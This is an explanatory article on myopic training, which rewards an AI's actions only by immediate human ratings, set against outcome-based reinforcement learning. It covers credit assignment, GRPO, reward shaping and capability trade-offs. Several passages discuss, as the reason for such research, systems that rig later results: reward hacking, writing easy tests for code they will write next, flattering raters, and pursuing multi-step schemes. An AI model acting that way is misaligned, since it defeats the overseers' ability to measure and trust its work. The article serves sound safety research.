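# The capability cost of training AI only on immediate human feedback

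## What is training on immediate human feedback, and what is the alternative?

In training on immediate human feedback, people judge each of an AI system's actions when the system takes it, before they can see what the action leads to. Their judgment alone determines whether the system becomes more or less likely to act that way again. The usual alternative also counts later results. If a sales chatbot closes a deal with its ninth message, training on results also reinforces whatever the chatbot did in the first eight. Some safety researchers would not train very capable systems on later results, because a system that learns from those results can also learn to rig them. Avoiding this training may make the system less capable, and how much less is an open question.

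### A thermostat that learns

Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. An untrained policy turns the heater on or off at random, while a sensible one turns it on below 70°F and off otherwise.

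Invented numbers show why timing matters. Suppose the room starts at 64°F, warms by two degrees in every step with the heater on, and cools by two in every step with it off. If the heater is on for the first step and then controlled by the sensible rule for four more, the room goes to 66, 68, 70, 68 and 70 degrees, for rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the heater is off for the first step and then controlled by the same rule, the room goes to 62, 64, 66, 68 and 70, for rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The return, which is the sum of the rewards from some point onwards, is 4 for switching the heater on at once and 2 for waiting.

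Designers often give distant rewards less weight by using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81, so the two returns become about 3.1 and 1.4. With γ at 0, only rewards at the present step count, and both returns are 0.

The value function gives the expected return from a situation under a given policy. If the thermostat tosses a coin for its first action and then follows the sensible rule, the value of a 64-degree room is 3, the average of 4 for switching the heater on and 2 for leaving it off (with no discounting). The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that value, which is +1 for switching the heater on and −1 for leaving it off. Yet the immediate reward is 0 for both, because the room is still too cold after one step either way.

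### Two objectives

Outcome training looks for a policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average, where rₜ is the reward for the present action:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

One-step training, also called myopic training, keeps the first term and drops the rest:

rₜ

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training of this kind and states both objectives. It notes that the short-term objective amounts to setting γ to 0, or to using a horizon of one, where the horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action.

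The learning rule can be the same in both cases. In the policy-gradient methods that Lambert describes, each update takes the parameter change that would make the chosen action more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good the action was. Outcome training uses the return or the advantage as that number, while one-step training uses the action's own reward, usually minus some average. For the thermostat in the 64-degree room, outcome training multiplies the change for "heater on" by +1, so the thermostat becomes more likely to turn the heater on. One-step training on the temperature reward multiplies the change by 0, so the thermostat keeps choosing at random.

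Outcome training has this advantage, but it must also solve a harder problem called credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. One-step training doesn't have this problem between steps, because each action gets its own score.

In the standard textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define a learning agent's goal as cumulative reward in the long run, not immediate reward. They would reward a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game. In their view, the reward should specify what to achieve and leave the program to learn how. A person who marks every chess move as good or bad goes against this advice by deliberately building the how into the reward, so the program's play will depend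 on that person's understanding of chess.

### How developers train language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turned them into usable assistants. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative replies to the same prompt, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they have the first model write replies, score them with the reward model, and update the first model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established this procedure, the comparisons covered 33,000 prompts and the last step used 31,000.

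The reward model turns comparisons into numbers through a simple formula. If it scores reply A at r(A) and reply B at r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

Each training episode in this procedure consists of one prompt and one reply. The prompt comes from a fixed collection, and the model's reply has no influence on the next prompt. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because each choice affects only its own reward. Even real conversations are usually handled this way. As Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regressing the Relative Future*, the common practice is to treat everything before the last reply as fixed context and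 to optimise only that reply. A clarifying question in the second turn then gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible in the fourth.

In the newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward by checking the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a test suite. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used it in a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to training its reasoning model R1. The reward comes from a different source than in RLHF, but the training often has the same structure. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional training with either reward as a one-step process in which the model receives a single prompt, gives a single reply and gets a single number as its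 reward.

Training works differently when the model acts as an agent, taking many actions in an environment that responds to them. Zhang and colleagues write the objective as the discounted sum of rewards, with a reward for completing the task, sometimes smaller ones for progress, and zero otherwise. In *SAPO* (2026), a training method for such agents, the model writes some reasoning and a command at every turn, the environment carries out the command, and the reward for the outcome comes when the episode ends. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the everyday example of a model talking with a customer, where the reward stays at zero until a purchase goes through or the problem is solved. Methods built for single replies do not carry over easily because, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, they assume that a reward directly follows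 each action, whereas here the result appears only after a long exchange.

### Three things people call immediate feedback

Suppose a resident of the 64-degree room marks the thermostat's actions, and those marks replace the temperature reward. What mark does the resident give when the thermostat turns the heater on?

A resident who rates only the direct effect of turning on the heater sees that the room is still cold and gives a low rating, or at best the same rating as for "heater off". A resident who thinks ahead expects the heater to warm the room and gives a high rating at once. A resident who waits ten minutes, feels the warmth and then gives a high rating is giving hindsight feedback, which is a rating made after seeing real or simulated consequences.

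Only the direct-effect rating and the forward-looking rating count as immediate here, because in both the person rates the action before seeing its later consequences. Rater foresight is the part of a rating that comes from predicting those consequences. Farquhar and colleagues call it "non-myopic approval" and distinguish it in theory from the instantaneous reward, but they add that the distinction can be subtle in practice because one rating may contain both. For example, a person may prefer one chatbot reply to another because of its tone or because of a guess about what will happen to someone who follows its advice, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

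An action's consequences shape hindsight feedback, even though the feedback can look immediate because each mark still attaches to a single action. If a system's first five actions lead to a state that wrongly impresses the rater, a rater who waits for that state will approve of all five, much as an algorithm that passes reward backwards would have reinforced them. Farquhar and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an overseer plays out the whole sequence in the real environment, observes the final reward and does the usual calculation by hand, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

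So a designer has two separate choices to make, when the person rates and how far the reward travels.

| | Reward reinforces only its own action | Reward also reinforces earlier actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Person rates before later effects are visible** | One-step training on immediate human feedback | Multi-step training on action-by-action ratings |
| **Person rates after seeing later effects** | Hindsight feedback, one action at a time | Outcome training on human judgments of results |

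Frequent feedback therefore does not make training myopic. A developer can collect a mark for every action and still add the marks up into a return, so that an early action gets credit for the good marks it leads to later.

### What counts as one step

These definitions depend on what counts as a single action. Sutton and Barto allow an action to be as small as setting the voltage of a robot's motor or as large as deciding whether to go to graduate school. In one of their exercises, the actions in driving could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, or choices about where to go.

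The same language model training run can be described differently depending on what counts as a step. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that RLHF is often presented as a one-step problem, with the entire response as a single action, but can equally well be described with every token as a step. Lambert reports that implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1 within a reply, so that the reward counts in full for every token. In one-step training, γ is 0. Both values apply to a preference-trained assistant, meaning one tuned on people's comparisons of single replies, because γ is 1 between the tokens of a reply and in effect 0 between one reply and the next.

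A model might work through a student's geometry problem in a 5,000-token reply and earn a reward if the final answer is right. The reward reinforces the decision, made around the 300th token, to draw an extra line through the figure. This is outcome training over the thousands of small choices within the reply, but it doesn't extend across replies. If the student comes back the next day still confused by the explanation, the reward for the reply that confused them doesn't change.

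Here, a step is whatever unit receives one reward: a token, a tool call, a reply or a whole task. Farquhar and colleagues define a step more narrowly, as ending with either a reward or a response from the environment that the model could react to. A coding agent that runs its tests twenty times and then receives a single reward has taken one step by the first definition and at least twenty by the second. Calling its training "one-step" would obscure that the reward reinforces everything the agent did along the way.

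With a larger step, the system can learn more from results within the step, so it loses less capability by ignoring what comes afterwards. But it also has more room to do something undesirable that the rater doesn't notice. Farquhar and colleagues mention a turn of dialogue or a single web request as natural step sizes, and advise designers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. Any estimate of the capability lost to one-step training therefore applies to a particular step size, and a small loss with long steps is only weak evidence of a small loss with short ones.

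### Short-sighted training, far-sighted behaviour

The word "myopic" describes which rewards the training counts and doesn't specify how the trained system reaches its decisions. Farquhar and colleagues compare such systems to ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token but still write coherent paragraphs.

If the thermostat is trained one step at a time on ratings from the resident who thinks ahead, it learns to heat a cold room, just as it would if trained on the full sum of temperature rewards. Outcome training takes later temperatures into account, but the rule it teaches, "on below 70, off otherwise", uses only the current temperature and involves no planning.

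A language model trained only on immediate feedback can still learn to plan. If raters give high marks to a good opening move in a long project, a model that thinks the project through before choosing the move will tend to score better, and one-step training will reinforce the thinking. Such planning improves the score only to the extent that raters can recognise a promising first move. The training also doesn't guarantee that a model has no long-range aims of its own. Farquhar and colleagues, citing an earlier critique by Richard Ngo, concede that a model might pursue multi-step schemes because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

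### Why anyone would pay, and for what

The case for one-step training is that it rewards each action only by that action's own rating, so the agent gains nothing by influencing later ratings. An agent that also benefits from future ratings has a reason to influence whoever or whatever will give them, for example by writing easy tests for code it will have to write next. One-step training does not prevent manipulation within a single step, so a flattering reply can still earn an undeserved rating.

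Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained this way will, almost by definition, collect less of the measured reward than one trained on the full sum. But measured reward includes whatever the system gained by reward hacking, meaning high reward earned through behaviour the designer did not want. A lower total is therefore weak evidence of the loss that matters, which is work done less well by the standards people actually hold.

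The thermostat's loss of capability can range from severe to zero, depending on how its actions are rated. It never learns to bring a 64-degree room back to a comfortable temperature if the ratings cover only direct effects, but it loses nothing if they come from a resident who understands heating. The resident's job is easy because there is one heater, two possible actions and a result within minutes. Someone rating the first design decision in a month-long software project, or one reply to a person in distress, has to predict far more with far less information. The size of the loss depends on how well people can make those predictions.

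## What does learning from later outcomes provide, and what does it cost?

Outcome training rewards actions after their consequences are known, so nobody has to predict them. The learning algorithm assigns credit to actions by comparing many attempts, so it can reinforce a good step even if every rater would have marked it down. But the reward is a noisy signal of which actions helped, and the signal gets weaker as tasks get longer.

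### One request, two objectives

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday but doesn't say how many people are coming. The assistant can guess the number or ask. Raters who see only this first reply give the guess 0.7 on average, because it looks like a finished job, and give the question 0.5. Guessing leads to a booking the user wanted 40% of the time, while asking first does so 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Before training, the assistant guesses half the time and asks half the time, so its average rating is 0.6 and its average success rate is 65%.

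| | Answer at once | Ask first | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-step training on the ratings** | 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 | Answers at once, succeeds 40% of the time |
| **Outcome training on success** | 0.4 − 0.65 = −0.25 | 0.9 − 0.65 = +0.25 | Asks first, succeeds 90% of the time |

One-step training lowers this assistant's success rate from 65% to 40%. As with the thermostat, raters who correctly predicted the consequences would have prevented this loss.

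A designer could also add the later success, discounted by γ, to the rating. If success comes one step later in both cases, answering at once is worth 0.7 + 0.4γ and asking is worth 0.5 + 0.9γ. Asking is worth more whenever γ is above 0.4, so training can discount later success fairly heavily and still reward the right choice in this case.

### How the final reward reaches the first reply

A policy-gradient algorithm solves the problem by applying the same multiplier to every action in a run, meaning one whole attempt at the task, including the first action. It stores the actions until the run ends, then calculates the multiplier by subtracting the average reward from the run's reward. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the average reward is 0.65, every action in a successful run gets +0.35 and every action in a failed run gets −0.65.

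The algorithm does not determine why a run succeeded. If the assistant asks a question in ten runs and answers immediately in another ten, a typical result is nine successes after asking and four after answering immediately. The one failure after a question counts against asking, and the four lucky guesses count in favour of guessing. These five runs train the assistant in the wrong direction, but the other 15 outweigh them. Measured against the overall success rate of 0.65, asking has an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.65 = +0.25.

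One update changes behaviour only slightly. Suppose the probability of asking is p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single adjustable number that starts at 0. With a learning rate of 1, the average update to θ is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward between asking and answering. That is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for outcome training and 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05 for one-step training on ratings. Outcome training therefore raises the probability of asking from 50% to 53.1%, while one-step training lowers it to 48.8%.

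A value function carries the reward back differently, one step at a time. In the standard procedure, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm repeatedly replaces its estimate for each situation with

average of (reward now + γ × estimated value of the next situation)

If γ is 1 and the estimates for the original request and the clarified request both start at 0, the first pass raises the clarified request's value to 0.9, because success follows directly from it. The original request's value rises to only 0.2. The algorithm values answering at once at 0.4 but asking at 0, because it used the old estimate for the clarified request. The estimates therefore favour the wrong action after the first pass. On the second pass, the algorithm values asking at 0.9, and the original request's value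 rises to 0.65. In a task with fifty steps, a reward at the end takes about fifty such passes to affect the estimate at the beginning.

With these values, the algorithm can score each action in a run separately. Suppose the assistant asks its question, gets a clear reply, and then books the wrong restaurant. The policy-gradient method above gives both actions −0.65. With the value function, the question gets 0.9 − 0.65 = +0.25, because it improved the assistant's prospects, and the booking gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. These two scores add up to −0.65.

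Developers of language models often do without a value function. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that training one takes a lot of compute and is particularly difficult when rewards are sparse. A common substitute is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1. GRPO runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, divides by the spread, and assigns the result to every action in that run. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this average describes the start of the task and goes out of date as the agent proceeds. Once the user has clarified the booking, success is already 90% likely, so a correct booking should get only +0.1. Measured against the average at the start, it gets +0.35.

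### What a system misses without outcomes

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) studied a real counterpart to the restaurant example in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They suspected that assistants rarely ask questions because annotators compare single replies, which makes a complete answer that guesses what the user meant look better than a question. They trained three open models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further on preferences between candidate questions, varying only the source of the preferences. One set came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. For the other, they simulated the rest of the conversation with users who meant different things by the same request, and preferred the question that got more of those users the answer they wanted.

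On 1,960 test questions, the Llama 3 model scored 31.5 out of 100 for how well its answers matched the correct ones. After further training, it scored 30.9 with single-turn preferences and 36.5 with simulated outcomes. For the other two models, simulated outcomes beat single-turn preferences by about 4.5 points. Some of the difference probably comes from better information rather than from looking further ahead, because the simulation used the known correct answers, which the reward model couldn't access. These models also had to ask a question every time. When Llama 3 could choose whether to ask, training on simulated outcomes raised its score only from 28.2 to 29.1.

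The preferences in this experiment are hindsight feedback, since each one concerns a single reply but depends on what followed. Many other useful steps look poor when an agent takes them. Pignatelli and colleagues' survey includes a game in which the agent must pick up a key early to open a door much later, and picking up the key earns no reward by itself. A coding agent that copies a database before changing it spends a minute producing nothing the user asked for. Training on outcomes can reinforce this habit, because runs with a copy more often succeed despite the agent's later mistakes.

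Recovering from a mistake can also look bad. An agent that discovers a flaw in its design and deletes an hour's work temporarily leaves the project with less code. A rater who considers only direct effects would mark this down, while outcome training reinforces it if such runs end well. But outcome training can also reinforce the original mistake. Suppose the mistake cut the chance of success from 80% to 30%, the repair raised it to 70%, and the run then succeeded. GRPO would reinforce the mistake and the repair equally, whereas an accurate value function would give the mistake a credit of −0.5 and the repair +0.4.

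The losses described so far involve steps that a good enough rater could have recognised. Outcome training can also find strategies that no rater foresaw, because a winning move is rewarded whether or not anyone understands it. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives the example of DeepMind's Go and Atari players, which passed through the human range of ability without a visible slowdown in learning. People rating each move could have rewarded only the moves whose merit they could see.

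### One reward for a hundred thousand tokens

Giving every action in a run the same credit is crude, especially in long runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts reasoning runs at between about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one. Runs in which a model acts as an agent commonly take 10 to 100 turns and 100,000 tokens or more. Runs in one software-engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of a wrong command in turn 3, dozens of later correct actions get the same penalty as that command.

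Averaging over many runs eventually removes this error, but the number of runs needed depends heavily on how much the step matters. If the difference must be twice its standard error, distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 40% one takes five or six runs of each kind, while distinguishing 51% from 50% takes about 20,000 of each. Most single steps in a long task are closer to the second case, since success also depends on everything else in the run.

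Ratings have the opposite weakness. Raters who consistently prefer the immediate answer by 0.7 to 0.5 provide a clear but misleading signal after a handful of comparisons. More ratings of the same kind only reinforce the mistake, whereas more runs bring an outcome-trained assistant closer to the truth about what leads to success. Choosing between the two kinds of training is therefore partly a choice between noise and bias, and only the noise shrinks with more data.

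Estimating credit separately for each step doesn't remove the noise, because the return observed after a step also depends on the agent's later actions, the environment's responses and the length of the run (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *AdaStep*, 2026). Their method keeps the step-level estimate where the variation in returns comes from the chosen action, and shrinks it towards the run's overall credit where the variation comes mostly from later chance. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and its method mixes step-level and run-level credit in proportions that vary by step.

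Later outcomes sometimes provide no training signal. GRPO uses differences in reward within a group of runs, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every run fails. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time and the developer samples eight runs, all eight fail 92% of the time. Intermediate ratings could still distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones.

### Ord's argument about information

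Ord measures the problem in bits. A success-or-failure reward carries at most one bit of information, which it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 at 1%, because the result is rarely a surprise. In pre-training, the model learns from every token by predicting the next token of existing text. Ord estimates a ceiling of 16 bits per token at the start and around 3 bits for most of the process.

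The reasoning models of 2025 produced more than 10,000 tokens before each reward, so they received less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. On software problems from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time at tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 needed around a million output tokens for each of these tasks, so training on them would yield less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that the shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

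Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that actual learning may fall short of them by different amounts in the two kinds of training. He adds that partial credit can convey more than one bit, and that a bit about whether the task succeeded may be worth more than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Reinforcement learning had clearly worked by the time Ord wrote, which he explains by saying that it teaches narrow skills in depth, so the shortage of information would appear as a lack of breadth.

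Ord's comparison is with pre-training, but human feedback also provides little information, since a person's choice between two replies carries at most one bit. Feedback on each action does arrive more often. In the software set-up with 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, marking every turn good or bad would provide up to one bit per 2,000 tokens. But somebody would have to produce those 64 marks, whereas a test suite can check the result automatically. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes nearly all the work it reviews on denser rewards as an attempt to get feedback on each step without having humans label the steps.

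In a follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much computing power to match the performance gain from letting a model think 100 times longer when it answers a question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

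### Adding step information without overruling the outcome

A developer can try to reduce the noise by combining the result with information about individual steps. The risk is that the two conflict. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, propose a method called TASPO that uses step information only to redistribute the credit that the outcome has already fixed. Each turn's credit is

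credit for the turn = credit for the whole run × weight

The weights are always positive, stay within a set distance of 1, and average 1 over the run. If the failed booking run has a credit of −0.65, TASPO might give the question a weight of 0.8 and the booking a weight of 1.2. The question then gets −0.52 and the booking −0.78, which still average −0.65. A good question in a failed run is penalized less than it would be without the weights, but its credit is still negative.

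The weights come from other attempts at the same task. A separate language model reads the successful runs and extracts guidance, such as which actions have to come before others. It then checks which parts apply to the run in question. TASPO compares the probabilities that the model in training assigns to its own past actions with and without this guidance. Actions that the guidance makes more probable get more of the credit in a successful run and less of the blame in a failed one.

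Yang and colleagues tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld, on a simulated shopping site and on questions that require search. TASPO improved on GRPO by 10.6% on average. On ALFWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.9% of the time without training, 74.2% with GRPO and 86.3% with TASPO. Training on a related step signal without any outcome reward reached only 28.1%, and it reduced the same model's accuracy on search questions from 31.7% to zero. The preprint leaves two of the method's settings blank, and other recent methods matched or beat TASPO in some tests.

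The step signal's failure when used alone is weak evidence about human ratings, because that signal came from the model's own probabilities. TASPO's guidance comes from finished runs, so it isn't immediate feedback. The final reward also still reinforces every earlier action, so any incentive to influence the final check remains.

### Outcome labels and step labels in theory

Part of the price of outcome training may come from the algorithms and not from the scarcity of labels. Developers have paid people to mark individual steps in mathematical solutions, on the assumption that results alone are much harder to learn from. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions the disadvantage is limited. They consider a fixed collection of recorded runs. In one version the learner sees the reward for each step, and in the other it sees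 only the total. The extra error from seeing only totals is at most proportional to

H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, C measures coverage, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. If everything else stays the same, a task with ten times as many steps may need 1,000 times as many runs to guarantee the same error. A learner that had to see every possible sequence of actions would need far more runs. With two choices per step, going from ten steps to a hundred raises the number of sequences from 1,024 to more than 10³⁰.

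The learner in the proof looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, fills them in, and then uses any ordinary algorithm for step rewards. Two errors could cancel, for instance if the learner credits the question with too much and the booking with too little. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't keep cancelling in situations that the runs visit often. Different runs reach and leave the same situation in different ways, so a wrong estimate for the first half of a run will eventually be combined with a second half that doesn't cancel it.

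The guarantee depends on C. For each situation and action, there is a ratio of how often the new policy would reach that situation and take that action to how often the recorded runs did. C is the largest of these ratios. If half the recorded runs include the clarifying question, a policy that always asks it has a C of 2. If one in a hundred does, C is 100. If none does, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

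This assumption is harder to meet for language models. A model's state at each token is the entire text so far, so two different runs almost never pass through the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single actions then amounts to covering whole runs, which can require exponentially more data as runs get longer. The theorem is better suited to a robot that can reach the same position along many paths.

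The theorem also doesn't compare outcome training with one-step training. Both learners try to maximise the total reward and differ only in how much detail they see. A second result in the paper has the same limitation. It shows that a learner can replace the true step rewards with the advantages of any policy, add them up over the run, and still arrive at the best policy. Action values, which are the advantages before subtracting the average, can fail as a replacement. In the restaurant example, a pointless second question leaves the chance of success at 90%, so it has an advantage of 0 but an action value of 0.9. An assistant that adds up action values would therefore increase its total with every pointless question it asked.

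A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, covers agents that gather their own data as they learn. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that outcome rewards are again almost as good as step rewards if a measure of the environment's complexity stays bounded. But the agent has to estimate rewards and values together, because if it fits step rewards first and then explores, it can get stuck permanently in uninformative regions. They also showed that outcomes may not be enough even when a task is short, by constructing two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d features. The number of runs an agent needs in these tasks grows roughly with the square of d when it gets step rewards, but exponentially in d when it gets only outcomes.

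### When a shorter horizon does better

An agent can also do worse by planning too far ahead when it has a poor idea of what its actions lead to. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate from data how their environment behaves, then plan using that estimate. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten situations and two actions each, and judged every plan with γ at 0.99, which means caring about roughly the next 100 steps. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 recorded runs. The best γ for planning was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased.

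The explanation is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data. When γ is 0, the best plan is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in every situation, so errors about consequences don't affect it. When γ is close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible plans in such a task could be the best one, depending on how the environment behaves, and an agent with little data may pick one that looks good only by chance.

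Jiang and colleagues express this as a limit on the total loss with two parts. The first part comes from ignoring distant rewards and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 0.99. The second comes from errors in the estimated environment. It falls as the data increases, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which rises from 1 when γ is 0 to 100 at 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99. The limit often exceeds the largest possible loss, which makes it too loose for choosing a horizon in practice, so the experiments are better evidence.

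The same pattern appeared in a harder problem, where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always earned the most reward, and the best number of steps increased as the limit rose from 5,000 to 100,000 simulations.

These results support a shorter horizon, but they don't show that it should be a single step. Low values of γ did comparatively badly once data was plentiful. With an accurate model and unlimited planning, a shorter horizon can't improve the plan, though *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a task's rewards and dynamics that keep the loss small. The immediate rewards in the random tasks were also arbitrary and included no forecast of what would happen next, unlike ratings from a person who thinks ahead.

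## In theory, when can a rater's foresight replace the agent's own lookahead?

The rater's foresight can fully replace the agent's lookahead when, in every situation the agent reaches, the rater gives the highest mark to the action with the best long-run result. One-step training then leads to the best possible policy. The rater's forecasts don't have to be exact. But a small error can cause a large loss in performance if it puts two actions in the wrong order, because the agent may repeat the mistake at every step.

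### Adding a forecast to the reward

A rating that includes a forecast is a case of reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra reward to guide a learner. Extra reward can easily teach the wrong behaviour. For example, if a coding agent gets a bonus point for every failing test it repairs, and training adds up its points, the agent can earn unlimited points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test.

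Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. If an action in s earns r and leads to s′, the shaped reward is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential is the number of passing tests and γ is 1. Breaking a test then subtracts one point and repairing it adds one, so the agent gains nothing by doing both. The basic intuition in teaching slides from Brown University (2024) is that the bonuses around any loop should add up to zero.

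The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Each step adds the potential of the situation it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. If the potential at the end is 0, only the potential of the starting situation remains, and no action can change that, so the policy that was best before shaping is still best afterwards. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had published a version of the positive result in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time. That extension matters if raters revise their forecasts during training.

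A forward-looking rating has almost the same form, with the rater's forecast for the next situation in place of the potential:

rating = r + γ × forecast for s′

The missing term, −Φ(s), is the same for every action in state s, so leaving it out doesn't change which action gets the highest rating. The omission does matter when training sums the ratings, which is why Jia and colleagues found that summed action values can fail where summed advantages succeed.

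*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) points out that shaping alone doesn't shorten the agent's horizon, because an algorithm with shaped rewards still estimates long-run consequences itself. In the paper's robot-control tests, agents learned worse with shaped rewards than with the original reward. To benefit from the forecast, the designer also has to shorten the algorithm's horizon.

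### A perfect forecast makes one step enough

Let the potential be V*, the optimal value function, which is the expected return from each situation s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. By definition, V*(s) is the highest average of r + γV*(s′) that any action in s can achieve, so the average shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

In the thermostat example, the return was 4 for turning the heater on at once and 2 for waiting, and the immediate reward was 0 either way. The shaped reward is 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 for "heater on" and 0 + 2 − 4 = −2 for "heater off", so a thermostat that learns from this step alone will turn the heater on. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) describes this as shortening the planning horizon to one step.

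One-step training therefore loses nothing if the rater is perfect, but the rater must then do the difficult part of the task. In chess, knowing V* means knowing whether every position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play. The ratings also have to cover every situation the agent gets into. Cheng and colleagues note that an objective counting only the first step from the starting position would teach the agent only its opening move.

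### What a small error can cost

Sun and colleagues then asked what happens when the forecast is wrong. They assume an estimate of V* that is off by ε in every situation. For some tasks and some estimates of this kind, an agent that always takes the best-looking single step loses at least on the order of

γε / (1 − γ)

An agent can instead optimise k steps of real reward and use the estimate only for the situation it reaches after them. Its loss is at most on the order of

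γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ)

If γ = 0.99 and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so an error of ε = 0.1 in the estimate is only a thousandth of the full range.

| Steps optimised (k) | Loss, constants omitted | Loss with the factor of 2 from the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The one-step figure is a worst case that some task reaches, while the figures for 10 and 100 steps are upper bounds for every task. In many tasks one-step choice loses far less than 9.9, and it loses nothing if the estimates rank the actions correctly.

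The losses differ so much because the agents rely on the estimate at different rates. With γ at 0.99, roughly 100 steps count towards the return. An agent with k = 1 uses the estimate at each of these steps and can lose up to 2γε, or about 0.2, every time, while an agent with k = 10 uses it about a tenth as often. But optimising over ten steps also lets a reward reinforce actions up to nine steps back, which removes part of the protection that motivates one-step training.

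*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a ceiling of 2γε/(1 − γ) on the loss from one-step choice, which is 19.8 in this example. The paper also extends the k-step ceiling to agents that look ahead using an approximate model of their environment. If the model assigns up to 1% of the probability to the wrong next situations, then with k = 10 and the same γ and rewards, the ceiling rises by about 198. That increase is more than the largest possible return, so the ceiling guarantees nothing. Replacing a rater's forecast with the agent's own lookahead helps only if the lookahead is more accurate.

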